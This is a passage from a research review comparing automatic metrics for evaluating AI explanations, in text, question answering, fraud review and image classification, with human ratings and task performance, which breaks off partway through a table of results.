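BERTScore and BLEURT beat chance in all four columns, by 4 to 15 percentage points. METEOR did best on VQA-X but worst on the diagrams, so a good result on one kind of explanation is weak evidence of how a metric will do on another. Across the three datasets in *e-ViL* combined, BERTScore had the highest correlation, 0.29, equivalent to agreement on about 60 per cent of pairs.

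The differences between datasets make sense because explanations in VCR, as Kayser and colleagues note, are more complex and speculative, so a good one can differ from the reference in more ways. The references are also imperfect. When annotators rated them alongside the four models' explanations without knowing which was which, the references averaged 79 out of 100, compared with 59 to 69 for the models.

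The figures for the diagrams are probably too high. Clinciu and colleagues wanted explanations whose quality most people agreed on, so they counted ratings of 5 or more as good and dropped any explanation for which the numbers of good and bad ratings differed by one or less. With three raters, this rule keeps only unanimous cases. It removed over 40 per cent of the explanations and left 142. Choosing the references by their ratings also helped the metrics, because they then measured similarity to explanations that these raters had liked. Even so, the 95 per cent interval for BLEURT runs from about 58 to 68 per cent of pairs.

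*Chain of Explanation* (2022) found somewhat stronger agreement for explanations of why a post is hateful. BLEURT's correlation with human ratings of informativeness was 0.50, equivalent to agreeing on 67 per cent of pairs, but on only 68 explanations. Agreement also depends on what people rate. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with votes on grammar but clearly disagreed with votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. A metric could therefore do better than chance partly by detecting ungrammatical sentences, which current language models rarely write.

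Good agreement on single explanations may not carry over to whole systems. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) examined whether BLEURT could replace a user study. Schuff and colleagues summarize the results as showing that even large differences between systems' automatic scores didn't appear in the human ratings.

### Highlighted evidence in question answering

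Schuff and colleagues ran their own study on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A system answers each question and marks the sentences that support its answer. In one example, the reference contains two sentences, and the system marks one of them and an irrelevant one. Its precision and recall are both 0.5, so its F1 is 0.5. The public leaderboard ranks systems by *joint-F1*, which multiplies answer precision by evidence precision, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products.

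The study covered ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones built from the correct answers and evidence. Each of 75 online workers saw 25 questions answered by a single system, so every system had five raters. Nine of the leaderboard systems have a meaningful joint-F1. The published averages are enough to count how often joint-F1 ranks two of these nine in the same order as people do, leaving out pairs with tied averages.

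| Human measure | Pairs in the same order as joint-F1 |
|---|---|
| Usability of the system | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Explanation helps me understand how the model reached its answer | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Time per question (shorter is better) | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| Mental effort (less is better) | 20 of 33 (61%) |
| Explanation helps me decide whether the answer is correct | 10 of 26 (38%) |

A random order of nine systems agrees with a given order on 78 per cent of pairs or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Usability is the only measure with agreement above this level, and its result would not be significant after a correction for five comparisons. People may also have rated usability by how often the systems were right rather than by their explanations, because the usability questions were about the system as a whole, and ranking the nine systems by answer accuracy alone produces exactly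 the same order as joint-F1.

The 38 per cent is not good evidence of disagreement either. Seven of the nine systems averaged between 6.1 and 6.3 out of 7 on that question. Five different people rated each system, so one strict rater could change the order. Time per question is the only measure of performance in the table, and reading quickly doesn't mean someone judged the answer correctly.

The artificial systems are more informative because the differences are large. Usability was 16 out of 100 when the answers were correct but the evidence came from unrelated articles, and 83 when correct answers came with the reference evidence. Joint-F1 also gives the unrelated evidence the lowest possible score, so it can identify obviously bad explanations.

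Another artificial system paired random answers with the reference evidence. Its joint-F1 was 0.02, yet people rated its explanations 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide whether the answer was correct. Good evidence helps a reader notice a wrong answer, but joint-F1 doesn't measure this because it multiplies the answer and evidence scores.

Schuff and colleagues describe the relationship between automatic scores and human ratings as weak because most values of Kendall's tau were below 0.5. That is a high threshold, since a tau of 0.5 means agreement on 75 per cent of pairs. They also found that the correlation between joint-F1 and the ratings declined for later submissions, and attribute this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. But there were only ten real systems, so each 12-month period contained only a few. A narrower range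 of scores among later systems would also lower the correlation, even if nobody had aimed for a high joint-F1.

### Predicting a model's other answers

An explanation can sound right and still give a reader false expectations about the model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it also to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

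Chen and colleagues call the property that this explanation lacks *counterfactual simulatability*. To measure it, they had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. Annotators then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. They could use common sense, so "all birds can fly" implies a yes to "Can penguins fly?". After discarding questions for which the explanation implied no answer, the researchers put the rest to the model:

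$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

$C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader inferred, and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer. A second score, *generality*, measures how varied the remaining questions are.

On yes/no questions about general knowledge, average precision was 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. Precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent when the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen, so the score can detect bad explanations.

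Measuring precision requires human readers, but they don't say whether they like the explanation. The researchers collected separate ratings of plausibility, which they defined as factual correctness and logical coherence. Each question had four explanations, two from each model. The researchers calculated the correlation between precision and plausibility within each set of four, so differences between easy and hard questions couldn't affect the result. The average Spearman correlation was 0.02, so the two measures would put about 51 per cent of pairs in the same order. Two annotators' plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.38, so the annotators would agree on the order of about 63 per cent of pairs.

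Noise could hide a weak correlation between precision and plausibility, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it can't explain the missing correlation. Precision is a noisy measure. About 59 per cent of the questions were usable, so each explanation's precision may rest on only around six yes/no answers. If the true precision of explanations of the same question varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a guess), a true correlation of 0.3 with plausibility would appear as roughly 0.1. The result is therefore better evidence against strong agreement than against weak agreement.

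The reference-overlap metrics BERTScore and BLEURT usually agree with human ratings on 55 to 65 per cent of pairs, while simulation precision agrees on close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Reference overlap measures how closely an explanation matches what a person would say, and people rating plausibility favour much the same thing. Simulation precision depends on how the model answers other questions, which those raters could not know.

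### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have collected both automatic scores and human judgements, but those described here don't give a correlation between the two for current language models.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 700 predictions in each phase, the 95 per cent interval for the gain in accuracy runs from about −3 to 7 percentage points. The gain is therefore too small to distinguish from no effect, although Hong and Roth interpret it as evidence that explanations help. The rise in confidence is much clearer, so people's confidence after reading an explanation is a poor guide to how much it helped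 them.

Language models gained more from the same kind of explanation. The models that Hong and Roth used in place of people improved by 15 to 31 points on average. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations improved other models' predictions by 4 to 11 points. The gain may not be the same size for people, though. On the questions that Hong and Roth gave to both, the model's prediction matched the person's only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would match about half. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.49 against 0.50), but on the narrower question of whether the explanation logically implied an answer.

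Another automatic metric measures *self-consistency*, meaning whether the input words that influenced the model's answer also influenced its explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained models to improve on this measure, then had three graduate students rate 80 explanations for plausibility. The average rating was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the retrained ones. The training had no visible effect on plausibility, but the original ratings were so close to the maximum that they left almost no room for improvement.

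Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, used automatic scores for explanations of automated fact-checking and also had 12 people rank 120 explanations. Rankings like these are well suited to counting how often a metric and a person prefer the same explanation in a pair. Such a count would need to name the faithfulness metric, because Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that faithfulness metrics can disagree substantially about the same text.

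New metrics are still being published without this check. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes seven formulas to measure how well an explanation works as a narrative, covering qualities such as fluency and links between cause and effect. It acknowledges that its evaluation relies on automated measures instead of large-scale human assessment.

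## Ratings by analysts reviewing real cases

People who review cases for a living see explanations while making decisions, and may judge them differently from volunteers who only rate them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with ratings in this kind of setting. The researchers, from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people. The cases came from five datasets covering card payments, consumer credit, home equity loans, income and risk in pregnancy.

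Reviewers saw each case's data and a model's risk score, usually with an explanation. They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The screen layout stayed the same, and the explanations differed only in which of eight versions of *Shapley values* they used. Reviewers weren't told which version they were seeing.

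### Eight versions of Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. For a model, the players are the input features. A program reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. The effect of a feature can depend on which others the model already has, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

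$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$.

As with deletion, calculating a Shapley value requires a stand-in for the features that are still "absent", and the eight versions differ only in which stand-in they use. Suppose the loan model's risk falls in a straight line as income rises. If the stand-in is a typical applicant's income of £30,000, the refused applicant's £24,000 gets a Shapley value of +0.10, because it is below typical. If the stand-in is zero, the same income gets −0.40, because it is well above zero.

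| Version | Stand-in for absent features | Sparsity (rank) | Stability (rank) | Insertion | Clarity (odds ratio) | Confidence (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Any value in a fixed range | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Values from real cases, kept together | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
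| Joint-marginal | Values from real cases, each feature drawn separately | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Values from real cases similar to this one | 5.7 | 4.7 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Values from a changed case with a different output | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from real cases with outputs in a chosen range | 2.2 | 6.8 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

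The ranks are averages over datasets and models, and 1 is best. The odds ratio for clarity compares each version with the average explanation, and the odds ratio for confidence compares each version with no explanation. If reviewers call the average explanation clear 70 per cent of the time (a guess), they would call a version with an odds ratio of 1.52 clear 78 per cent of the time, and one with an odds ratio of 0.68 clear 61 per cent of the time.

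### The best scores and the clearest explanations

The filtered conditional version scored best on sparsity, insertion and *contrastivity*, which measures how much an explanation changes when the model's decision changes, but reviewers found it less clear than average (95 per cent interval for the odds ratio about 0.54 to 0.86). The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the lowest clarity rating. Reviewers found the joint-marginal version clearest (interval 1.19 to 1.94), although it ranked fifth on sparsity and tied for last on insertion.

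The published averages are enough to count how often each metric ranks two versions in the same order as the reviewers did, excluding ties.

| Metric | Same order as clarity | Same order as confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 15 of 27 (56%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Contrastivity | 12 of 28 (43%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Deletion | 8 of 25 (32%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Sparsity | 8 of 28 (29%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
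| Insertion | 6 of 26 (23%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

Most of these figures are below 50 per cent, but eight versions are too few to show that a metric does worse than chance. Without ties, a metric's agreement is significant at the 5 per cent level only if it matches at most 5 or at least 23 of the 28 pairs. The two human ratings agreed with each other on only 17 of 27 pairs (63 per cent), so no metric could closely match both.

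### Agreement on single cases

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether an individual explanation's metric scores predicted how the reviewer rated it. They used a mixed-effects regression that controlled for case difficulty, the error in the model's score, and the reviewer's experience and expertise. Reviewers found explanations less clear when the model was uncertain, so without these controls a metric could appear to predict clarity just by detecting hard cases.

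None of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparsity was negatively associated with confidence. The paper discusses the direction of these effects more than their size, so it matters how small an effect the study could have detected. Judging by the standard errors for the eight versions, the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a metric should have a margin of error of roughly 10 per cent of the odds that a reviewer calls an explanation clear. A correlation of 0.3, equivalent to agreement on 60 per cent of pairs, would change those odds by about 75 per cent. Overlap between the metrics and differences between reviewers would widen the margin, but the study should still have detected an effect of that size. It could have missed a correlation of 0.1, which would change the odds by about 20 per cent.

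The sparsity result is harder to interpret. The team measured sparsity with the L1/L2 ratio, which is lower for sparser explanations. If they put this ratio into the model unchanged, a negative association means that people were more confident with sparser explanations. They conclude the opposite, which is right only if they reversed the ratio first, and they don't report whether they did. The averages for the eight versions do little to settle this, since the sparser version produced more confidence in 12 of 27 pairs. The team has released the review data, so other researchers could check.

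### How good a test it was

The comparison was unusually fair because every version used the same models, cases and layout. But reviewers saw only the four features with the largest Shapley values, while the metrics used every feature, up to 54 for card payments. Reviewers couldn't tell whether the rest of the attribution was spread over two more features or fifty. The study therefore tests whether sparsity predicts ratings of a chart already cut to four bars, and provides little evidence about whether people would prefer a short explanation to a long one.

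Some explanations were also inaccurate. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute in a live system, so the team trained neural networks to estimate them. For six versions, the estimated top feature matched a slower, more precise calculation 80 to 90 per cent of the time. For the conditional version it matched 63 per cent of the time, and for the counterfactual version 53 per cent. These two versions raised people's confidence the most, even though they often put the wrong feature at the top.

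The two-point clarity scale loses a lot of information, because many ratings are tied. If 70 per cent of ratings are "clear", 58 per cent of random pairs are ties. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and on four of the five datasets no more than 13 per cent of participants reported knowing the subject. The professionals' clarity ratings were similar to the other participants', but five people are too few to show much about analysts in general.

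Feedzai has a commercial interest in this field, but the results reflect poorly on a kind of explanation common in its industry, so a bias in favour of explanations is less of a worry.

### Confidence without accuracy

No version improved the accuracy of reviewers' decisions. The odds ratios, compared with no explanation, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 and averaged about 0.95. But the evidence against a modest improvement from any single version is weak. The interval for the conditional version runs from about 0.68 to 1.44, so if reviewers were right 75 per cent of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 67 to 81 per cent of the time with one. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, treat odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20 as effectively no effect, but none of the eight intervals fits inside that range.

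The effect on confidence is easier to see. The mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions each raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49 to 58 per cent. Clearer explanations didn't necessarily produce more confidence. The joint-marginal version raised the odds by only 20 per cent, which could be due to chance, while the filtered conditional version raised them by 30 per cent even though reviewers found it confusing.

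Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. That is plausible, but greater confidence alone doesn't show it, because reviewers may have been underconfident without explanations. A more direct test would check whether explanations make people accept the model's score more often when it is wrong.

Other studies have found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first decided alone, then saw an AI prediction, then an explanation of it. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses with explanations than with the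 AI's diagnosis alone. But in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations didn't significantly change participants' confidence, although participants welcomed them.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that explanations improve decisions. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured decision-making reported better diagnostic performance. But most of the 34 made comparisons such as doctors' accuracy before and after they received help. If the help included both an AI prediction and an explanation, the prediction alone may have produced the gain.

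### Two earlier studies of fraud analysts

Two earlier studies did separate the effect of an explanation from that of the model's score. Both used the same three professional analysts, who reviewed online purchases that were hard for a retailer's fraud model to classify. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three kinds of feature attribution. These were LIME and two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP (a fast way of computing Shapley values) and TreeInterpreter. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions.

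| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2024 | Dollar regret, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 59.5 | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and model score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 44.6 | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Plus TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 45.7 | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 43.0 | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Plus LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 50.3 | 57.7 | 11.6% |
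| Plus random features | – | 82.7% | – | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Plus irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | – | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 study, the model's score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. In the 2024 study, the score made them faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed them down by 6 to 16 seconds per case and did not improve accuracy.

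The biggest change was the share of fraud. Jesus and colleagues used a sample that was half fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real share for such transactions, about 15 per cent. Analysts who are used to approving most purchases will miss a lot of fraud in a balanced sample, and in 2021 they caught only 25 to 36 per cent of it. Amarasinghe and colleagues also let analysts refer a case to a senior colleague, and raised the number of transactions per condition from 200 or 300 to 500.

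They replaced accuracy with *dollar regret*, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With their settings, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counts as a loss of $300 and blocking a legitimate one as a loss of $80. The change was sensible because, when 15 per cent of purchases are fraudulent, approving everything is right 85 per cent of the time, which is more accurate than the analysts were in any condition. Yet it lets all the fraud through, for a regret of about 13 per cent if fraudulent and legitimate purchases are of similar value.

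The two studies disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 accuracy gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not. Pooling the three methods in the 2021 study gives a gain of about 7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0 to 15. The equivalent interval for 2024 is about −4 to 4 points. The studies clearly differ on the effect of the model's score, which reduced accuracy in the first and raised it in the second.

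Neither study compared ratings with standard metrics, but together they show that ratings can be unstable, even from the same three people. In 2021, the analysts liked LIME least. Jesus and colleagues suggest that its explanations were too repetitive, since the same feature appeared in 90 per cent of them. In the later study, LIME had the best ratings. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that analysts felt they had high-quality information in 68 per cent of cases with LIME, 64 per cent with TreeSHAP and 60 per cent with TreeInterpreter. They were "sure" of their decision in 36 per cent of cases with LIME and 24 per cent with the score alone. LIME also had the highest regret, but the difference was not significant. The questions differed between the two studies, and the analysts saw the methods one after another, so practice may have affected the ratings.

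The analysts could still recognise bad explanations. In the 2024 study, some explanations listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp. Analysts rated the information they had as much worse with these explanations than with none, but their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations.

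## Tests of what people can do with an explanation

People can like an explanation that teaches them nothing, so some researchers replace ratings with tasks that have right and wrong answers. A loan officer might use an explanation to judge whether an applicant will repay, which tests the officer's own decision. The officer might instead judge whether the model's forecast is right, which tests whether the explanation helps the officer catch the model's mistakes. In forward simulation, the officer predicts the model's output, which tests how well the officer understands the model. Scores on these tasks measure the usefulness that many researchers hope ratings reflect.

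### Emotions in partly masked faces

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, asked 62 online workers whether partly hidden faces were happy or angry. The visible pixels were those an explanation method had ranked most important to an emotion-recognition network. Each face appeared ten times in a row, with between 5 and 60 per cent of its pixels showing, and workers could answer "I don't know". With ten faces and three methods, each worker gave 300 answers.

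Workers were most accurate with pixels chosen by guided backpropagation, which traces positive influences back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the neurons layer by layer, came second. The plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, came last. The gap was widest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible.

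The researchers computed the automatic score by giving the same masked faces to the network and ranking the methods by how well it still recognised the emotion. No clear order emerged, and the plain gradient sometimes came first. The researchers concluded that scores computed without people don't represent what makes an explanation useful to people.

The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because the network classified faces poorly. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that it classified about 59 per cent of 114 unmasked faces correctly. Always answering "happy" would have been right for 61 per cent. The score also treats the true emotion as the right answer, whereas deletion and insertion follow the network's own prediction. It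 therefore penalises maps that faithfully explain the network's mistakes.

The workers' results may not reflect faithfulness either. Guided backpropagation tends to trace edges, and the outline of a mouth helps people recognise a smile whether or not the network relied on it.

Biessmann and Refiano also found that when the network was wrong, workers gave the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. They interpret this as a harmful bias towards the algorithm. But workers who saw the plain gradient chose "I don't know" much more often, so they gave fewer answers, including wrong ones. This could explain at least part of the difference.

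### Judging whether a classifier is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 lay people on a more practical task. Participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Half saw everyday images from the large ImageNet collection, and half saw photographs of 120 dog breeds. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, many because the researchers had altered the image slightly to fool the classifier.

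One group in each half saw no explanation. The others saw one of four kinds:

- a heatmap from Grad-CAM
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the classifier's output
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label

| What participants saw | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
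|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Plus Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Plus extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Plus eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Plus similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Participants did about as well with the heatmaps that ignored the classifier as with Grad-CAM. Those heatmaps could be faithful only by accident, so there is little sign that participants benefited from whatever Grad-CAM showed about the classifier's reasons. If they didn't, even a perfect measure of faithfulness could have predicted almost nothing about how well they did.

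Nguyen and colleagues then compared accuracy with three metrics, image by image. The first was the pointing game. The second, *intersection over union* (IoU), is the area shared by the highlighted region and a human-drawn box around the object, divided by the total area the two cover. The third counts a map as correct if a box around its highlighted region has an IoU above 0.5 with the human-drawn box. All three measure whether a map marks the object, which isn't the same as faithfulness.

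For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with accuracy were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the thresholded version of IoU. The other nine correlations, for Grad-CAM on dogs and extremal perturbation on both sets, were between −0.12 and 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues fairly describe the metrics as poorly correlated with performance. A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to agreement on about 57 per cent of pairs, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 52 to 62. The correlation's p-value is about 0.007, which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 correlations.

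The true correlation could be stronger, because only about two people saw each image with a given heatmap, so an image's measured accuracy was usually 0, 50 or 100 per cent. If the share of people who would answer correctly varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points (a guess), even a metric that predicted this share perfectly would correlate at only about 0.6 with measured accuracy. The observed correlation of 0.22 would then correspond to one of almost 0.4 with the accuracy of a large crowd.

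The correlations also cover only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each set. On these images, participants are accurate whenever they accept the label. Participants tended to accept more labels, right or wrong, when they saw an explanation (the eye-catching object heatmaps were an exception). A metric that predicted accuracy on these images might therefore predict only how persuasive a map is.

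### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger forward-simulation experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the attention checks and other screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Most also saw a saliency map for each image they studied. The researchers hid the maps during the tests because a map can reveal the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

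There were three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the second, a classifier separated two families of leaves that can't be told apart by shape. In the third, a classifier often confused two kinds of fox from ImageNet. In the first and third tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so participants who just named the right animal would score 50 per cent.

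The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had studied maps by the accuracy of people who had not, and combined the results of the three tests into a *utility* score. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. In the last test, for example, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the husky classifier's outputs with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 63 per cent for those who had not studied maps.

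| Maps shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Three methods were significantly better than no map for huskies and wolves (Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad) and three for leaves (the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients). No method helped with foxes.

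Colin and colleagues plotted each method's utility against its deletion score and found a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. Some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Two other faithfulness metrics, insertion and μFidelity, predicted utility no better. The researchers suggest that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may make explanations less useful, but six methods are too few to support this.

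They had more success with a different formula. It takes the image patches that a method marks as most important for each of the two classes and measures how similar they look. For huskies and wolves, the method with the least similar patches was the most useful, and ranking the methods from least to most similar patches matched their ranking from most to least useful on all 14 pairs of methods without ties. The rankings matched on 8 of 13 pairs for leaves and 9 of 14 for foxes.

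Colin and colleagues' explanation makes sense. A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If the classifier relies on snow for one class and grass for the other, a participant can work out the rule from the map. If it relies on the ears of two similar foxes, the map doesn't show whether their shape, color or some other property matters. But the researchers tried this explanation after faithfulness and complexity had failed to account for the results, so it needs a test on new data.

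### A comparison that included ratings

Baer and colleagues review a more recent experiment that compared three saliency methods using self-reports, tests of understanding and metrics. The three types of measure didn't agree on which method was best. The analysis covered 166 people, mostly graduates in information technology, who each saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. They estimated how often a classifier was right for each of 12 classes of image. Their estimates were wrong by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Ratings of trust and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups.

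Grad-CAM helped people more, but guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics and probably should have done best on five. The researchers treated a low sparseness score as better, but the software they used computes the Gini index, which is higher for sparser maps.

They also checked whether the maps' scores predicted people's errors within each method, and found significant associations in both directions. These associations came from only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. One class with an unusual accuracy could therefore shift every participant's errors and make a chance association look significant.

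### What a few methods can't settle

With only three methods, even a perfect match between a metric and human performance isn't statistically significant. A mismatch is equally uninformative, because a metric that correlated at 0.7 with usefulness across a wide range of methods would still rank at least one of the three pairs in the wrong order more than half the time.

Six methods are better, but the correlation is significant only if the metric puts at least 14 of the 15 pairs in the same order as human performance. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of six methods would miss it about five times in six. Deletion's failure to predict utility is therefore consistent with its being either a moderately good metric or a useless one.

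The order of methods by human performance also changes from task to task. In Colin and colleagues' data, only 5 of the 12 untied pairs of methods have the same order in the utility scores for huskies and for leaves. A metric that always ranked Grad-CAM above the plain gradient would be right about huskies and wrong about leaves. Some of this is noise, since five of the six methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13 for leaves, and with about 30 people per method, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. But a real difference between the tasks is also likely, because the plain gradient picks out fine detail such as leaf veins, while Grad-CAM marks broad areas such as a snowy background.

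Methods also differ in many ways at once, a problem that more participants wouldn't solve. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches of colour, while guided backpropagation produces thin outlines. In the experiment with information technology graduates, the original photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind LIME's and absent behind those of guided backpropagation. The photographs also appeared separately, but the overlay alone could have made Grad-CAM easier to use. Baer and colleagues argue more generally that differences in performance between methods can't be attributed to correctness alone, because the maps also differ in appearance, sparsity and complexity.

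People can also succeed at image tasks without the explanation. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study often made the right decision when the heatmap largely missed the object, presumably because they could see what was in the photograph.

### Explanations made wrong on purpose

Researchers can avoid these problems by changing the quality of an explanation themselves and randomly assigning people to different versions. Baer and colleagues describe three earlier such experiments, which all compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), wrong written explanations of architectural styles reduced people's accuracy both during the collaboration and when they later worked alone.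 *Explanations Considered Harmful* (2024) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles.

These experiments show that explanations can do harm, but they provide little evidence about metrics. A metric usually has to distinguish between two partly correct explanations, not a correct one and a false one. The experiments also measured how well people did the task with the AI, so wrong explanations may have affected whether people believed the AI rather than what they understood about the model.

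### Correctness at four levels

Baer and colleagues designed their own experiment to fill this gap. They generated curves of 200 points by adding a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, to a line that wandered at random. A simulated AI labeled a curve "Class A" if it had an added peak and "Class B" if it had an added valley. The random line had peaks and valleys of its own, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

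A heatmap on each curve showed which part the AI had used. In the fully correct version, the highlighted region covered the added feature. For the other versions, the researchers slid this region sideways until 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped with the feature. The 55 per cent version was shifted by about 14 points. The colours and smoothness of the heatmaps stayed the same. Even the fully correct heatmap showed only where the feature was, so participants still had to learn that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

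The 200 participants each saw one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. The heatmaps stayed visible throughout. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
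| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
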